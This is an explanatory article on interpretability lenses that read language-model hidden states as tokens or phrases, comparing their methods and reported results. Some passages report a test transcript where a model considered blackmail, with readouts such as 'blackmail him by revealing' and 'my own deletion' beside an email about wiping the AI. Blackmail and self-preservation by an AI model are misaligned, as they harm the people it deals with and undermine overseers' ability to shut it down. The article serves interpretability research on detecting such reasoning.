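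A continuation's vector describes which preceding texts make the continuation likely. That depends on language, grammar and style as well as meaning, so the vector need not correspond to a human concept. For example, "hole" after "black" and "noir" after "trou" complete names for the same thing, but one is likely in English text and the other in French, so their vectors may be quite different.

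## Reading hidden states one token at a time

A hidden state from a middle layer has as many dimensions as the final one, so anyone with the model's weights can multiply it by the unembedding matrix and list the highest-scoring tokens. Researchers call such methods lenses. They score single tokens rather than whole continuations, and they differ in how they transform the state before multiplying it.

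### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens, which dates from 2020, only applies the final normalisation. From the hidden state h_ℓ at layer ℓ, it gives each token y the probability

p_ℓ(y) ∝ exp(u_y · norm(h_ℓ))

The final state is h_ℓ plus the updates the later layers add. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) explain in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens sets those updates to zero. This does little harm if the later layers only sharpen a prediction that is already there, but the logit lens also relies on every layer using the same coordinates as the final layer.

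Suppose the toy model's state in a middle layer is (−1, 2), and the remaining layers rotate every state 90 degrees clockwise. The final state is then (2, 1), and the most likely next token is "black". But the logit lens gives "hole" the highest score, 3.5, when applied to the middle state. The middle state fully determines the prediction, but its coordinates don't match those of the output vectors.

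Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens worked reasonably well for GPT-2 but not for several other models. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token was often the one the model had just read rather than a plausible next token. The lens was also biased towards some tokens regardless of the text. Averaged over many texts, the predictions from most layers of GPT-Neo 2.7B were 4 to 5 bits away from the model's final predictions. On the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differed by only 0.0068 bits.

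Their remedy, the tuned lens, applies the output layer to A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ, where the matrix A_ℓ and the vector b_ℓ are trained for each layer to match the model's final predictions as closely as possible. In the toy model, A_ℓ would become the rotation. The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted the next token better.

However, a method that shows the answer early is of little use to a researcher who wants to see the intermediate steps. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026, gives an example in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify the planet Mars before it could complete the prompt with "red". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the model's depth onwards, with "Mars" only at lower ranks. The logit lens showed "Mars" and then "red", but before 58% of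 the depth it produced fragments such as "vah". In the early layers, the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity, and its advantage there came almost entirely from b_ℓ, which is the same for every text.

### The J-lens

The method that Gurnee and colleagues propose, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, isn't trained to predict the output. It uses the effect that a small change in a hidden state would have on the final states. A matrix called the Jacobian records these effects. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in the i-th number of a final state per unit of change in the j-th number of the earlier state. A change at position t can affect the final state at t and, through attention, at every later position t′. The J-lens averages over all of these positions and over many texts:

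J_ℓ = average over texts, t and t′ ≥ t of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The readout then uses J_ℓ in place of all the remaining layers:

p_ℓ(y) ∝ exp(u_y · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens.

Apart from the normalisation's divisor, which doesn't affect the ranking, each token's score is an inner product with the hidden state itself, as Gong and colleagues spell out:

u_y · (J_ℓ h_ℓ) = (J_ℓᵀ u_y) · h_ℓ

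Here u_y includes the learned weights of the normalisation, so each token has a fixed direction J_ℓᵀ u_y at each layer. J_ℓᵀ carries every output vector back across the remaining layers, just as a transposed matrix carried the vector for "hole" back across the word "black" in the idealised model with one map per token. The table shows the result for the toy model's middle state (−1, 2), leaving out the normalisation.

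| Token | Output vector | Logit lens score | J-lens direction | J-lens score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| black | (1, 0.5) | 0 | (−0.5, 1) | 2.5 |
| white | (0.5, 0.2) | −0.1 | (−0.2, 0.5) | 1.2 |
| hole | (−0.5, 1.5) | 3.5 | (−1.5, −0.5) | 0.5 |

The J-lens scores equal the model's logits because the toy layers apply the same rotation to every state. In a real model, the Jacobian varies from text to text, so its average is only an approximation.

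Gurnee and colleagues made their lens by averaging over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens, although a lens made from ten texts already did better than the logit and tuned lenses. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) reports that the calculation takes, for each text, one backward pass per number in the hidden state. Once the lens is made, reading a state takes a single matrix multiplication.

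The Anthropic team compared the three lenses on six kinds of prompt, each with a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens ranked these concepts highest on all six, though its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step factual questions. The tuned lens came last, and found almost none of the concepts on the two kinds where the next token was a full stop or a line break. However, it was the best at predicting the next token, and through most of the network the J-lens was worse at this than the logit lens. Next-token accuracy is therefore a poor test of whether a J-lens works.

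The useful layers are in the middle and later part of the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, places them at about 38% to 92% of the depth of Sonnet 4.5. *U-Space* (2026), which applies the method to models' uncertainty, reads every model at two thirds of its depth. In the last few layers, all three lenses converge on the next token.

### What the averaging removes

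A Jacobian computed from one prompt reflects both a model's general disposition to say a concept's name and how the model uses the concept in that prompt. Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobians over many texts to isolate the disposition.

One of their prompts is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Strengthening the representation of a spider should make "8" more likely here. In most other texts it wouldn't, but it might well make the word "spider" more likely later. Suppose a small push along the spider direction raises the logit of "8" by 2 in the 1% of texts that ask about legs, and has no effect on it elsewhere. Suppose it also raises the logit of "spider" by 0.2 in half of all texts. The average effects are 0.02 for "8" and 0.1 for "spider", so the averaged lens associates the direction mainly with "spider".

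A high J-lens score for "black" thus means that states like this one tend to make the model output "black", now or later, across texts in general, though it may not do so in this text. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the top J-lens token was "orange" across a range of layers. In the final layers it changed to "edly", the rest of the word.

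Averaging can also hide a concept. If a direction raises the logit of "yes" in half of all texts and lowers it equally in the other half, its average effect on "yes" is zero, even if the model depends on that direction every time. Petrowitsch and colleagues cite supporting work by Ostrow and colleagues, who found that the J-lens favours directions whose effects grow from layer to layer and stay consistent across positions and contexts.

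### A small component with a large effect

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the J-lens directions matter more to what a model reports than the rest of its hidden state. They gave Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a concept, took the hidden state just before the answer, and subtracted the average state for 100 other concepts to get a concept vector. They then approximated this vector by a positively weighted sum of 16 J-lens directions. The sum accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance.

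Next, they asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and name it in one word. Before it answered, they replaced the representation of its chosen item (soccer, for example) with that of another (rugby) at every position. They did this with the pure J-lens directions and with each part of the concept vectors, scaling all the changes to the same size. The table shows how often the new item reached the model's top five outputs.

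| What the researchers swapped | New item in the top five |
|---|---|
| pure J-lens directions | 88% |
| the part of the concept vectors built from J-lens directions | 59% |
| the remainder of the concept vectors | 5% |

Even the remainder's 5% fell to zero when the team held the relevant J-lens components at their original values, so the remainder had apparently worked by changing those components in later layers.

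The contrast between 59% and 5% is more informative than the small share of variance. Sixteen directions can't cover much of a space with thousands of dimensions. If a hidden state had 5,000 numbers, the best 16 of 100,000 random directions would account for about 5% of a random vector, but that 5% would have no special influence on the model's answer.

Part of the contrast follows from how the directions were chosen, since the J-lens selects directions that make a model say a token and the test requires the model to say one. A second experiment reduced this problem by using 90 questions with an unstated intermediate concept, so the model had to answer with a different word from the one the researchers swapped. Swapping the J-lens part of the intermediate concept's vector produced the matching answer in 61% of cases, and swapping the remainder did so in 28%. When the J-lens components were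 held fixed, swapping the remainder worked in only 6% of cases. The remainder had more effect here than in the naming test, but most of that effect still depended on the J-lens components.

Swaps also require more accurate directions than readouts. A readout that uses a slightly wrong direction for "soccer" may still rank the word near the top. But subtracting that direction leaves some of the concept in place, and making the change larger to compensate also adds more error.

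### When an averaged Jacobian is a good readout

One could also obtain a matrix for each layer by fitting a straight-line relation between its hidden states and the final ones. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, work out when this gives the same matrix as the J-lens. Let f(h) be the average of the present and future final states that follow from a hidden state h. The linear map with the smallest squared error has the slope Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹. If the hidden states have a Gaussian distribution, a theorem by the statistician Charles Stein gives

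average of ∂f/∂h = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹

The proof uses integration by parts to move the derivative from f to the density of the hidden states. For a Gaussian, the derivative of the log density is linear in h, which turns the average into a covariance.

Real models depart from this ideal in two ways. f is nonlinear, so no linear map can match it exactly, and the hidden states aren't Gaussian, so the averaged Jacobian differs from the best linear map. Yan and colleagues found that both errors shrank towards the last layer of Qwen3 8B, which is consistent with the J-lens's poor results in early layers.

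The argument has a gap, however, because the final states also depend on hidden states at other positions. Suppose one number in a final state equals h + 2c, where h comes from the position under study and c from another position. Its derivative with respect to h is 1. If h and c are Gaussian with variance 1 and correlation 0.5, the best linear prediction from h alone has a slope of 2, because h also helps predict c. So the two methods can disagree even when everything is Gaussian and linear. The derivative is better for reading a particular state because it leaves out information that merely tends to accompany that state. This may be one reason the tuned lens, which is also fitted to outputs, shows the answer early.

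Yan and colleagues also measured which pairs of positions have the largest Jacobians, and found that a small share of the pairs dominated. Many of these linked a position to itself or a nearby one, so much of the "future" in the J-lens is only the next few tokens. Others involved a few positions that influenced many later ones or drew on many earlier ones.

Building the lens from only the 20% of pairs with the largest Jacobians made intermediate concepts easier to find. On average, a concept appeared in the top ten at 22.1 combinations of layer and position, up from 18.7. On two-step factual questions, the count fell slightly, from 16.6 to 16.4. Keeping only 1% of the pairs lowered the overall average to 16.5, so the pairs with smaller Jacobians aren't all noise.

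### Variants for the early layers

Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether early layers contain little that a model could put into words or whether the J-lens fails to read what is there. The R-lens, a variant by Camila Blank and colleagues, suggests that the J-lens misses at least some of this content.

Many models multiply two quantities in each feed-forward network, both computed from the same state. If both equal x, their product is x², which is 9 at x = 3. The derivative there is 6, so multiplying it by x gives 18, twice the true value. Such errors can build up over many layers. The R-lens halves the derivative, which gives 3 × 3 = 9. It also treats the divisor in the normalisation and one factor of the activation function as constants, much as Golden did to split a final state into one term per input token. These changes affect how the lens is calculated and leave the model's output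 unchanged.

When a model was asked for the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at the word "sushi" by layer 2, while the J-lens showed it only at layer 14. This is evidence that an early state can contain a readable concept that the J-lens does not show, though the input vector could already link sushi to Japan. The R-lens had no advantage in the smallest models tested.

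*J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides a J-lens and an R-lens for each of eight models, with the same 25 texts for each pair. For two models that route each token through a few of many feed-forward networks, the developers tried several versions of the R-lens and kept the one with the best readouts. Comparisons with the standard J-lens in those two models may therefore favour the R-lens.

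Another variant, the J++-lens of Ayonrinde and Lindsey, makes similar changes to the derivative and also replaces the single average. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, it sorts each layer's hidden states into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each cluster, and combines the eight matrices with positive or negative weights. The developers fitted these weights to make the lens show known intermediate concepts. The J++-lens therefore needs labelled examples, unlike the J-lens, and good results on similar questions are partly due to that fitting.

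### Concepts longer than one token

All of these lenses end with the unembedding matrix, so a concept can appear under its own name only if that name is a single token. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in the text an AI system reads. The J-lens shows this concept as the separate tokens "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to recognise that they belong together.

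Fragments are harder to interpret. In one transcript where a model considered blackmail, the J-lens showed "black" and "ext" among its top tokens. But "black" near the top of a readout could come from a black hole, black coffee or blackmail. If "hole" also ranks high, a black hole becomes a better guess, but the readout still has no score for the whole phrase.

Adding the J-lens directions for "black" and "hole" wouldn't give a direction for "black hole", because the sum, like a sum of output vectors, would leave out the effect of "black" on the probability of "hole". The template lens, the oracle lens and the Concept Lens try to find directions for whole phrases instead.

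*Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of AI agents that give in to a majority, works around the limit by looking for parts of a name. It checks the first token of each main word, leaving out common words such as "University", and counts the name as present if any of these tokens ranks in the top 100. The study then subtracts the rate for an unrelated name to correct for tokens that often rank high whatever the text. But for "black hole" either word would be enough, so a state about blackmail could count as a match.

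The concepts a lens can show also depend on the tokenizer. Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, including one that means "what does it mean". Researchers who applied the J-lens to Qwen3.6 27B found this token in readouts for ambiguous sentences. Another model might represent the same concept, but if its vocabulary has no single token for it, the J-lens can show only separate words.

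### Lists of words without their relations

Even if the vocabulary included every phrase, the readout would still not show how concepts relate. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a list with "spider", "legs" and "eight", which shows that the three concepts are present but not how the model binds them together.

Suppose one text compares a black hole with white coffee, and another compares a white hole with black coffee. If a hidden state were only the sum of a direction for each word, the two texts would produce the same state and the same list of tokens. If the model also binds each word to a role, as in the representations that Zhang and McCoy fitted, the states would differ. The lists could still be the same, because each token's score measures the state along only one direction. The order of the list wouldn't show which color goes with which noun, because tokens are ranked by score,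 not by the order or grammar of the text.

The reader has to supply the missing relations, usually from the prompt, and can easily get them wrong. At some positions, Gurnee and colleagues couldn't make sense of the top tokens. They don't know whether these readouts are noise, concepts without a single-token name, or meaningful content they failed to recognise, and they haven't measured how often such readouts occur.

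## Reading hidden states as whole phrases

The J-lens direction for a token is an average gradient that measures how a small change in a hidden state affects that token's logit. A phrase such as "black hole" has no logit of its own, because the model can compute the probability of "hole" after "black" only when "black" is already in the text. Gurnee and colleagues note that computing a gradient for a phrase therefore requires first sampling its initial tokens.

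One could insert "black" into a text, run the model on the result and take the gradient of the logit of "hole" with respect to the state before "black". The average of such gradients over many texts would serve as A_black in the idealised model with one map per token. But this method would need new runs of the model for every possible first token, whereas the J-lens needs only one matrix per layer for the whole vocabulary. The inserted "black" would also make no sense at most points in most texts.

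### The template lens

Gurnee and colleagues use a method that doesn't need the gradient, which they call the template lens. They listed about 12,700 common words and asked Claude to write short passages for each one, worded so that the word should come next but never appears. A passage for "photosynthesis" might end with "Plants turn sunlight into sugar through". They then ran the model under study on these passages and averaged its hidden states at the last position, separately for each layer. Because the passages lead up to the whole word, it doesn't matter how many tokens the word takes.

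Write μ_w for the average state before the word w, and μ and Σ for the mean and covariance of the states over all passages. The direction for w, its template, is

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small number that keeps the inverse stable. Subtracting μ (centring) removes what the passages have in common. Multiplying by the inverse covariance (whitening) gives less weight to directions in which hidden states vary a lot anyway. Suppose a state has two independent numbers with variances of 9 and 1, and the states before "black hole" exceed the mean by (3, 1). The template is then about (0.33, 1). Both differences are one standard deviation, and each adds 1 to the score.

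Stein's theorem, which related the J-lens to a fitted linear map, also relates it to the template. Let g(h) be the probability that w comes next after the state h. If the states are Gaussian,

average of ∇g(h) = Σ⁻¹ × average of g(h)(h − μ) = p(w) Σ⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

where p(w) is the overall probability of w and the second step is Bayes' rule. Apart from λ, the template therefore points along the average gradient, although nobody has differentiated anything. Real states aren't Gaussian, and the next word also depends on states at other positions, so the resemblance is looser in practice. *Template lens* (2026), a small replication on Qwen3.6 27B by a pseudonymous developer, found a median cosine similarity of 0.115 between templates and J-lens directions for single-token words. That is far more than chance would produce in 5,120 dimensions, but the directions are clearly not the same.

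In the transcript where a model considered blackmail, the template lens showed "blackmail" where the J-lens had shown only fragments of the word. On a question with photosynthesis as its intermediate concept, the template lens showed the whole word, while the J-lens showed only "phot". Templates also worked in a concept swap. When asked the nationality of Tchaikovsky, described only by two of his ballets, the model answered "Russian". After Gurnee and colleagues swapped the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven, it answered "German", and the reverse swap worked on a question about Beethoven. Swapping the J-lens directions for the first tokens, "tch" and "beeth", produced neither result.

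They then tested 126 questions whose intermediate concepts took one to four tokens. The J-lens often ranked single-token concepts in its top ten but did much worse as the names got longer. Averaging its scores over a name's tokens didn't help, perhaps because a state can lead to "black" without yet giving "hole" a high score. The template lens did about equally well at every length. Swaps on 112 pairs of concepts, 59 of them multi-token, followed the same pattern. For single-token concepts, neither lens was consistently better. The template lens was slightly worse at readouts and somewhat better at swaps in these tests, but the order reversed on another set of 50 concepts.

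The replication found a similar contrast with only 12 words. At layer 60, the template lens picked the right word out of the 12 for at least 92% of held-out passages, whatever the word's length in tokens. The J-lens ranked the word's first token in its top ten for 92% of passages when the word was one token long, but for only 67% at two tokens, 33% at three and 0% at four. Because the J-lens ranked all 248,320 tokens in the vocabulary instead of choosing among 12 words, its decline with length is more informative than the gap between the lenses. But that decline is based on very few words, since only two of the 12 had three tokens and only two had four.

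The template lens has several faults. Like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the answer in early layers instead of the intermediate concept. In the last layer, it predicts the model's next word poorly, ranking it in the top ten only 67% of the time. A few words also rank high in many texts where they are irrelevant, and Gurnee and colleagues remove them from the list.

The biggest restriction is that someone has to choose the list's entries in advance, and each one takes a few hundred runs of the model. The template lens in *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* has 13,731 entries, including "ice cream" and "New Zealand", but no such list could include every phrase a model might represent.

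### Letting the model describe the state

Methods that generate text can read a hidden state without a list of candidate phrases. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) runs a model on a source text and saves one hidden state. It then runs the model on a second text with a placeholder, such as "Tell me facts about x", replaces the hidden state at "x" with the saved one, and lets the model continue writing. Kaplan and colleagues used this technique to have Llama 2 write out a word from the hidden state at the word's last token. According to Gong and colleagues, SelfIE (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) also has a language model describe an inserted state.

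Ghandeharioun and colleagues used such descriptions to follow a name through the layers of Vicuna 13B, a chat model based on Llama. Their second text listed a few names with descriptions and ended with the placeholder, where they inserted states from the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales". With states from layers 1 to 3, the model described a country. With states from layers 4 and 5, it described a royal title, and with the state from layer 6, Diana herself, including her dates and her marriage to Prince Charles. This fits the evidence that a name's last token takes in information from the earlier tokens over the first few layers, and a list of single tokens could not show this as clearly.

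However, the dates may not have been in the hidden state. If the state only identified Diana, the model could have added the rest from what it learned in training as it generated text. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that later layers can still add information, although moving a state to a new text prevents any more from coming from the source text.

The model's additions can also contradict the source. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from Concept Lens, gave a model a text about a purple broccoli. It then inserted the hidden state at "broccoli" into a question asking whether the colour of x is green or purple, and the model answered "green". The paper repeated this test with many objects in four Llama and Qwen models, using texts that gave each object its second most common colour. For objects with a strongly expected colour, the models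 answered with the colour in the text only 23% to 48% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. These rates were 11.8% to 28.5% lower than for other objects, depending on the model.

Their remedy subtracts the model's habitual answer. They ask the same question with the ordinary word "broccoli" in place of the inserted state and calculate

corrected logit = (1 + α) × logit with the inserted state − α × logit with the ordinary word

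where α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the ordinary word gives "green" a logit of 4 and "purple" 1, and the inserted state gives them 3 and 2. "Green" still wins. With α = 1, the corrected logits are 2 and 3, so "purple" wins. In its more stable version, the correction raised the share of matching colours to between 49% and 73%.

The less expected colour was the right answer in all these cases, though, which favours the correction. Even an inserted state that conveyed only "some vegetable" would weaken the preference for green, so the corrected answer could be "purple" although the state contained nothing about colour. Testing the method on green broccoli as well would show how much of the improvement comes from the hidden state.

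### The oracle lens

The oracle lens also produces free text, but training ties that text to the hidden state. Gurnee and colleagues built it for Claude Haiku 4.5 with two additional models. They trained one, the reconstructor, to turn any phrase into a vector, using templates as the training data. The other, the oracle, reads a hidden state and proposes a short list of phrases. According to Gong and colleagues, the oracle's first training examples come from a dictionary of phrase vectors, which an algorithm uses to break hidden states down into phrases. Reinforcement learning then rewards the oracle if the vectors for its K phrases can rebuild the state:

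h ≈ c_1 v_1 + … + c_K v_K, with no c below zero

The reconstructor doesn't change during this stage. If both models kept learning together, they could develop a code in which a phrase stands for something other than its ordinary meaning.

The finished oracle's phrases accounted for an average of 31% of the whitened variance in hidden states from the assistant's replies in held-out conversations. This figure isn't comparable with the 6–7% for J-lens directions, which was a share of the unwhitened variance in another model's concept vectors.

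Whole phrases can be much easier to interpret than single tokens. In the blackmail transcript, the readout near the end of an email included "blackmail him by revealing" and "personal leverage over him". At most positions, the phrases looked like text that might come next, but at full stops and line breaks they often looked like comments on the situation. At the timestamp of an email announcing that an AI system would be wiped, one phrase was "This would be equivalent to my own deletion". When Gurnee and colleagues let the model continue from the same point, it wrote only ordinary text such as "2 hours ago".

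A phrase can help rebuild a state even if it isn't exactly right, because similar phrases have similar vectors. In *thinkies v3*, a public collection of 1.58 million phrase vectors for one layer of Qwen3.6 27B, a phrase's nearest neighbours often share its general scenario but not its details. For example, the neighbours of a phrase about euthanising a puppy mostly describe violence against many kinds of defenceless victims. So when a readout mentions blackmail, the general idea is probably more reliable than details such as whom the model would blackmail.

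Open versions of the oracle lens for Qwen3.6 27B explain less of the variance. Those in *Oracle Lens* explained 15% to 19% with eight phrases. The phrase lists used as training targets set a ceiling of 48%, so there are much better lists than the ones the trained model finds. Doubling the training examples from 100,000 to 200,000 didn't help. In *Oracle Lens (AO)*, reinforcement learning raised the share for another version from 12.0% to 15.5%, although these figures come from a different set-up.

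*What one activation says about a silent bug* (2026) tested an open oracle lens on faulty computer code, with clean versions of the code as controls. The model received the code without any question, and the lens read a single hidden state at the end of the file. The lens missed many bugs, scoring 0.40 on those that make a program crash and zero on those in the values a program computes. It seldom reported bugs in clean code, with a false-alarm rate of 0.005 on 24 clean versions.

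### Concept Lens

Gong and colleagues' Concept Lens proposes phrases and scores them in separate steps. It needs an existing J-lens or R-lens but no additional trained model. In their example, Llama 3.1 8B has to name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and the intermediate concept is a black hole. At layer 24, the J-lens ranks "black" eighth.

The method treats tokens from the top 100 of this ranking as possible first tokens of a phrase. It gives each one to the model together with the original text, and the model completes the phrase, so "black" might lead to "black hole" or "black body". The method keeps up to 25 candidate phrases per layer, each with at most four tokens.

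To get a vector for a candidate, the method places it in a carrier prompt, which tells the model to remember the concept and then states that the capital of France is Paris. The method reads the hidden states in the sentence about Paris. That sentence never changes, so any differences between its states come from the concept the model has just read. The vector for a concept C is a weighted average of these states:

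v_C = Σ_t α_t (h_t(C) − μ_t)

Here h_t(C) is the state at position t, and μ_t is the average state at that position for 300 single-token words. The weights α_t are determined from the same 300 words, with more weight given to positions whose states more closely match the words' J-lens directions.

If the hidden state h under study comes from another layer, the method looks for a vector at that layer that has nearly the same effect on the final layer as v_C. It then calculates

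score = unit(norm(J_ℓ v_C)) · norm(J_ℓ h)

where "unit" scales a vector to length 1. For a vocabulary token, the token's output vector takes the place of norm(J_ℓ v_C), so tokens and phrases can share one ranking. "Black hole" comes first in the example. The probability with which the model proposed a phrase doesn't affect its score, so a familiar phrase has no built-in advantage at this stage.

In the test with split words such as "air" and "port", these vectors picked out the original word's J-lens direction from among 500 in 98.0% to 99.8% of cases, depending on the model. The first piece alone or the average of both pieces succeeded in at most 66.8%. The carrier prompt evidently lets the model reassemble the word. But "black hole" has no J-lens direction to compare with, so this test can't show that the vectors for phrases are as accurate.

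A smaller test is closer to the problem of telling "black hole" from "black coffee". Gong and colleagues took 37 pairs of concepts with the same first token and checked whether the hidden state from each concept's prompt matched that concept better than the other. With Concept Lens, both comparisons were correct for 19 to 26 pairs, depending on the model. Averaging the directions of a concept's tokens succeeded for 18 pairs in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 22 for Concept Lens, but for only 7 in each of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 14B.

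### Finding the right phrase

The main test used 2,400 prompts, each with an unstated intermediate concept of two to four tokens. A readout counted as successful if the concept reached the top ten of the joint ranking at any layer in a middle range. The table gives average percentages for five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters.

| Method | Concept among the candidates | Concept in the top ten | In the top ten if the researchers add it to the candidates |
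|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Lens with the J-lens | 43.5 | 36.6 | 89.0 |
| Concept Lens with the R-lens | 61.7 | 54.5 | 89.9 |
| Template lens | 25.7 | 21.7 | 74.0 |

Most failures happened because the right phrase was never a candidate. The R-lens did better than the J-lens because it supplied better clues, and its advantage almost disappeared when the correct concept was added to the candidates. Completing a phrase is easier, and models given the prompt and the correct first token produced the rest of the concept exactly in 89.9% of cases.

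The template lens's low score also comes mostly from missing candidates. Gong and colleagues gave it a list of 38,400 entries, three times the original number, but the list included only about a quarter of the concepts. When a concept was on the list, the template lens ranked it in the top ten about 84% of the time. Concept Lens with the J-lens did equally well on the concepts it had proposed.

A phrase's presence on the candidate list is little evidence about the hidden state, because the model can also generate candidates from the prompt. For example, it can produce "black hole" from the description of trapped light. When the researchers left out the first-token clue, the right phrase was still a candidate in 54.1% of cases on average, compared with 61.7% with clues from the R-lens. In Qwen3.6 27B, leaving out the clue raised the share from 43.0% to 61.7%.

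The scores depend on the hidden state. Gong and colleagues kept the candidates fixed and replaced the hidden state with one from a partner prompt, which asks for the same property of a different concept. The original concept ranked in the top ten in 60.5% to 87.0% of cases with the original state, depending on the model, and in 0.7% to 10.1% with the replacement.

But ranking phrases by how likely the model is to write them, without using any middle-layer state, did almost as well in three of the five models. When the right phrase was already a candidate, this ranking put it in the top ten in 82% to 88% of cases in those models, compared with 85% to 90% for Concept Lens. Concept Lens also had an attempt at every layer in the range, while the likelihood ranking had only one attempt. The prompts describe their concepts so closely that reading the hidden state adds little to reading the text.

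A readout is more useful when the text doesn't lead so directly to the concept. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer, "Noor is the youngest", to a consistent puzzle and a contradictory one. Concept Lens favoured "youngest person" for the consistent puzzle and "contradiction between the statements" for the contradictory one. In another example, "humour or irony" ranked 3rd for a sarcastic use of a phrase and 4,930th for a sincere one. Gong and colleagues present these examples as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often such readouts are right.

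Success also depends on the prompt's wording. Gong and colleagues rewrote 1,518 of the prompts in three other forms, such as a direct question, and tested the J-lens version on three models. The success rate was 43% to 56% on Gemma 3 12B, compared with 37% on the full original set, but only 0.3% to 4.2% on Qwen3 14B, down from 31.5%. The researchers suggest that Qwen may not consistently form the intermediate concept under the new wording. If so, some failures in the main test may also come from the model rather than the lens.

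A direct comparison with an open oracle lens was inconclusive. All the methods read the same layer of Qwen3.6 27B, just before the range where first tokens become easy to read, and could give ten outputs per prompt. The concept appeared in 2.2% of readouts from the oracle lens, 2.8% from Concept Lens with the R-lens and 1.1% from Concept Lens with the J-lens.

The methods differ more clearly in the time and money they require. Once a J-lens exists, preparing Concept Lens for 52 layers of this model takes at most 0.1 hours on an A100, a data-centre chip. The template lens takes 20 to 30 hours, plus $1,500 to $2,000 for writing passages, and Gong and colleagues estimate 2,000 to 4,000 hours for an oracle lens that reads one layer. The template lens is the fastest to use because its vectors already exist, taking about half a second per prompt compared with 4.4 seconds for Concept Lens.

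### Swapping whole concepts

Gong and colleagues also used the vectors to change the models' answers. For a prompt that requires concept C and a partner that requires D, they scale both vectors to length 1 and edit the hidden state in several layers:

h′ = h − (h · v_C) v_C + β v_D

The first change removes the component along C, and the second adds D. β equals the size of D's component in the partner prompt, so it isn't tuned to produce the desired answer. The removal covers the last 12 positions of the prompt, and the addition covers as many positions as D has tokens. The table gives average percentages over the five models, with 2,400 trials per model.

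| Edit | New answer in the top ten | Old answer still in the top ten | New answer in and old answer out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Lens with the J-lens: remove C and add D | 46.0 | 16.2 | 39.8 |
| only add D | 40.3 | 32.1 | 28.1 |
| only remove C | 4.5 | 36.0 | 1.3 |
| Template lens: remove C and add D | 15.7 | 64.9 | 5.0 |
| Add a random direction | 3.4 | 93.9 | 1.3 |

Results with the R-lens were similar, at 41.5% in the last column. Success rates varied widely between models. With the J-lens, the full swap succeeded in 59.0% of trials in Llama 3.3 70B but only 15.7% in Qwen3.6 27B.

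Adding D could promote the new answer because the vector for "black hole" also favours related words such as "event horizon", without the model having to work out the answer from the concept. The effect of removing C is harder to explain this way, since it often pushed the old answer out of the top ten without promoting a particular alternative. But the random control only added directions, so it doesn't show whether removing another component of the same size would lower the old answer's rank as much.

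The template lens did much worse here than in the tests by Gurnee and colleagues, where its swaps worked about equally well for short and long names. The two teams used different models, prompts and methods of swapping. The developer of the small replication had mixed results with a simpler edit that added the difference between two average states. The edit changed the model's answer for the birthplace of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russia to Germany or Austria, but the reverse edit didn't change the answer. A control edit that exchanged "fire" for "mirror" also disturbed the text.

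Whitening may also make templates better at detecting concepts than at changing them. In the two-number example, the states before "black hole" exceeded the mean by (3, 1), but the template was (0.33, 1). Adding a multiple of the template therefore changes mainly the second number, whereas the states before "black hole" differ from the mean mainly in the first.

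## What these readings show about a model's knowledge

If a lens lists "black hole" and "light" for a hidden state in a text about collapsed stars, a researcher might conclude that the model knows light can't escape from a black hole. That conclusion could mean any of four things, each of which needs its own evidence: that the words often occur together in the training text, that someone can decode the fact from the model's vectors, that the model uses the fact to work out other answers, or that it would state the fact in reply to a question.

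| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The words are associated in the training text | word counts, or a pattern in the vectors that disappears after shuffling them among the tokens |
| Someone can decode the fact from the model | correct predictions for new items, and better ones than simple word vectors give |
| The model uses the fact | a change to its representation that changes later answers as predicted, when other changes of the same size don't |
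| The model would assert the fact | complete answers to questions in several wordings |

A fact can satisfy one of these and fail another. For example, Nguyen and Leng could read the true answers to many TruthfulQA questions from Llama 2's hidden states even though the model picked false answers.

### Categories in the output vectors

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) propose that output vectors mirror the hierarchy of WordNet, in which an owl is a bird and a bird is an animal. They had earlier derived concept directions from pairs of opposites such as "king" and "queen", but "animal" has no natural opposite. They therefore look for a vector that, when added to the final hidden state, makes all animal words more likely without changing their relative odds.

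Adding a changes the log-odds of "dog" over "cat" by a · (u_dog − u_cat), where the output vectors are centred and whitened. For this to be zero, a must have the same inner product with every animal token. The researchers scale a so that this inner product equals a · a. If the vector b for "bird" is roughly an average of bird tokens, which are all animals, then a · b also equals a · a, and so

a · (b − a) = 0

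The vector for "bird" is then the vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular part that separates birds from other animals.

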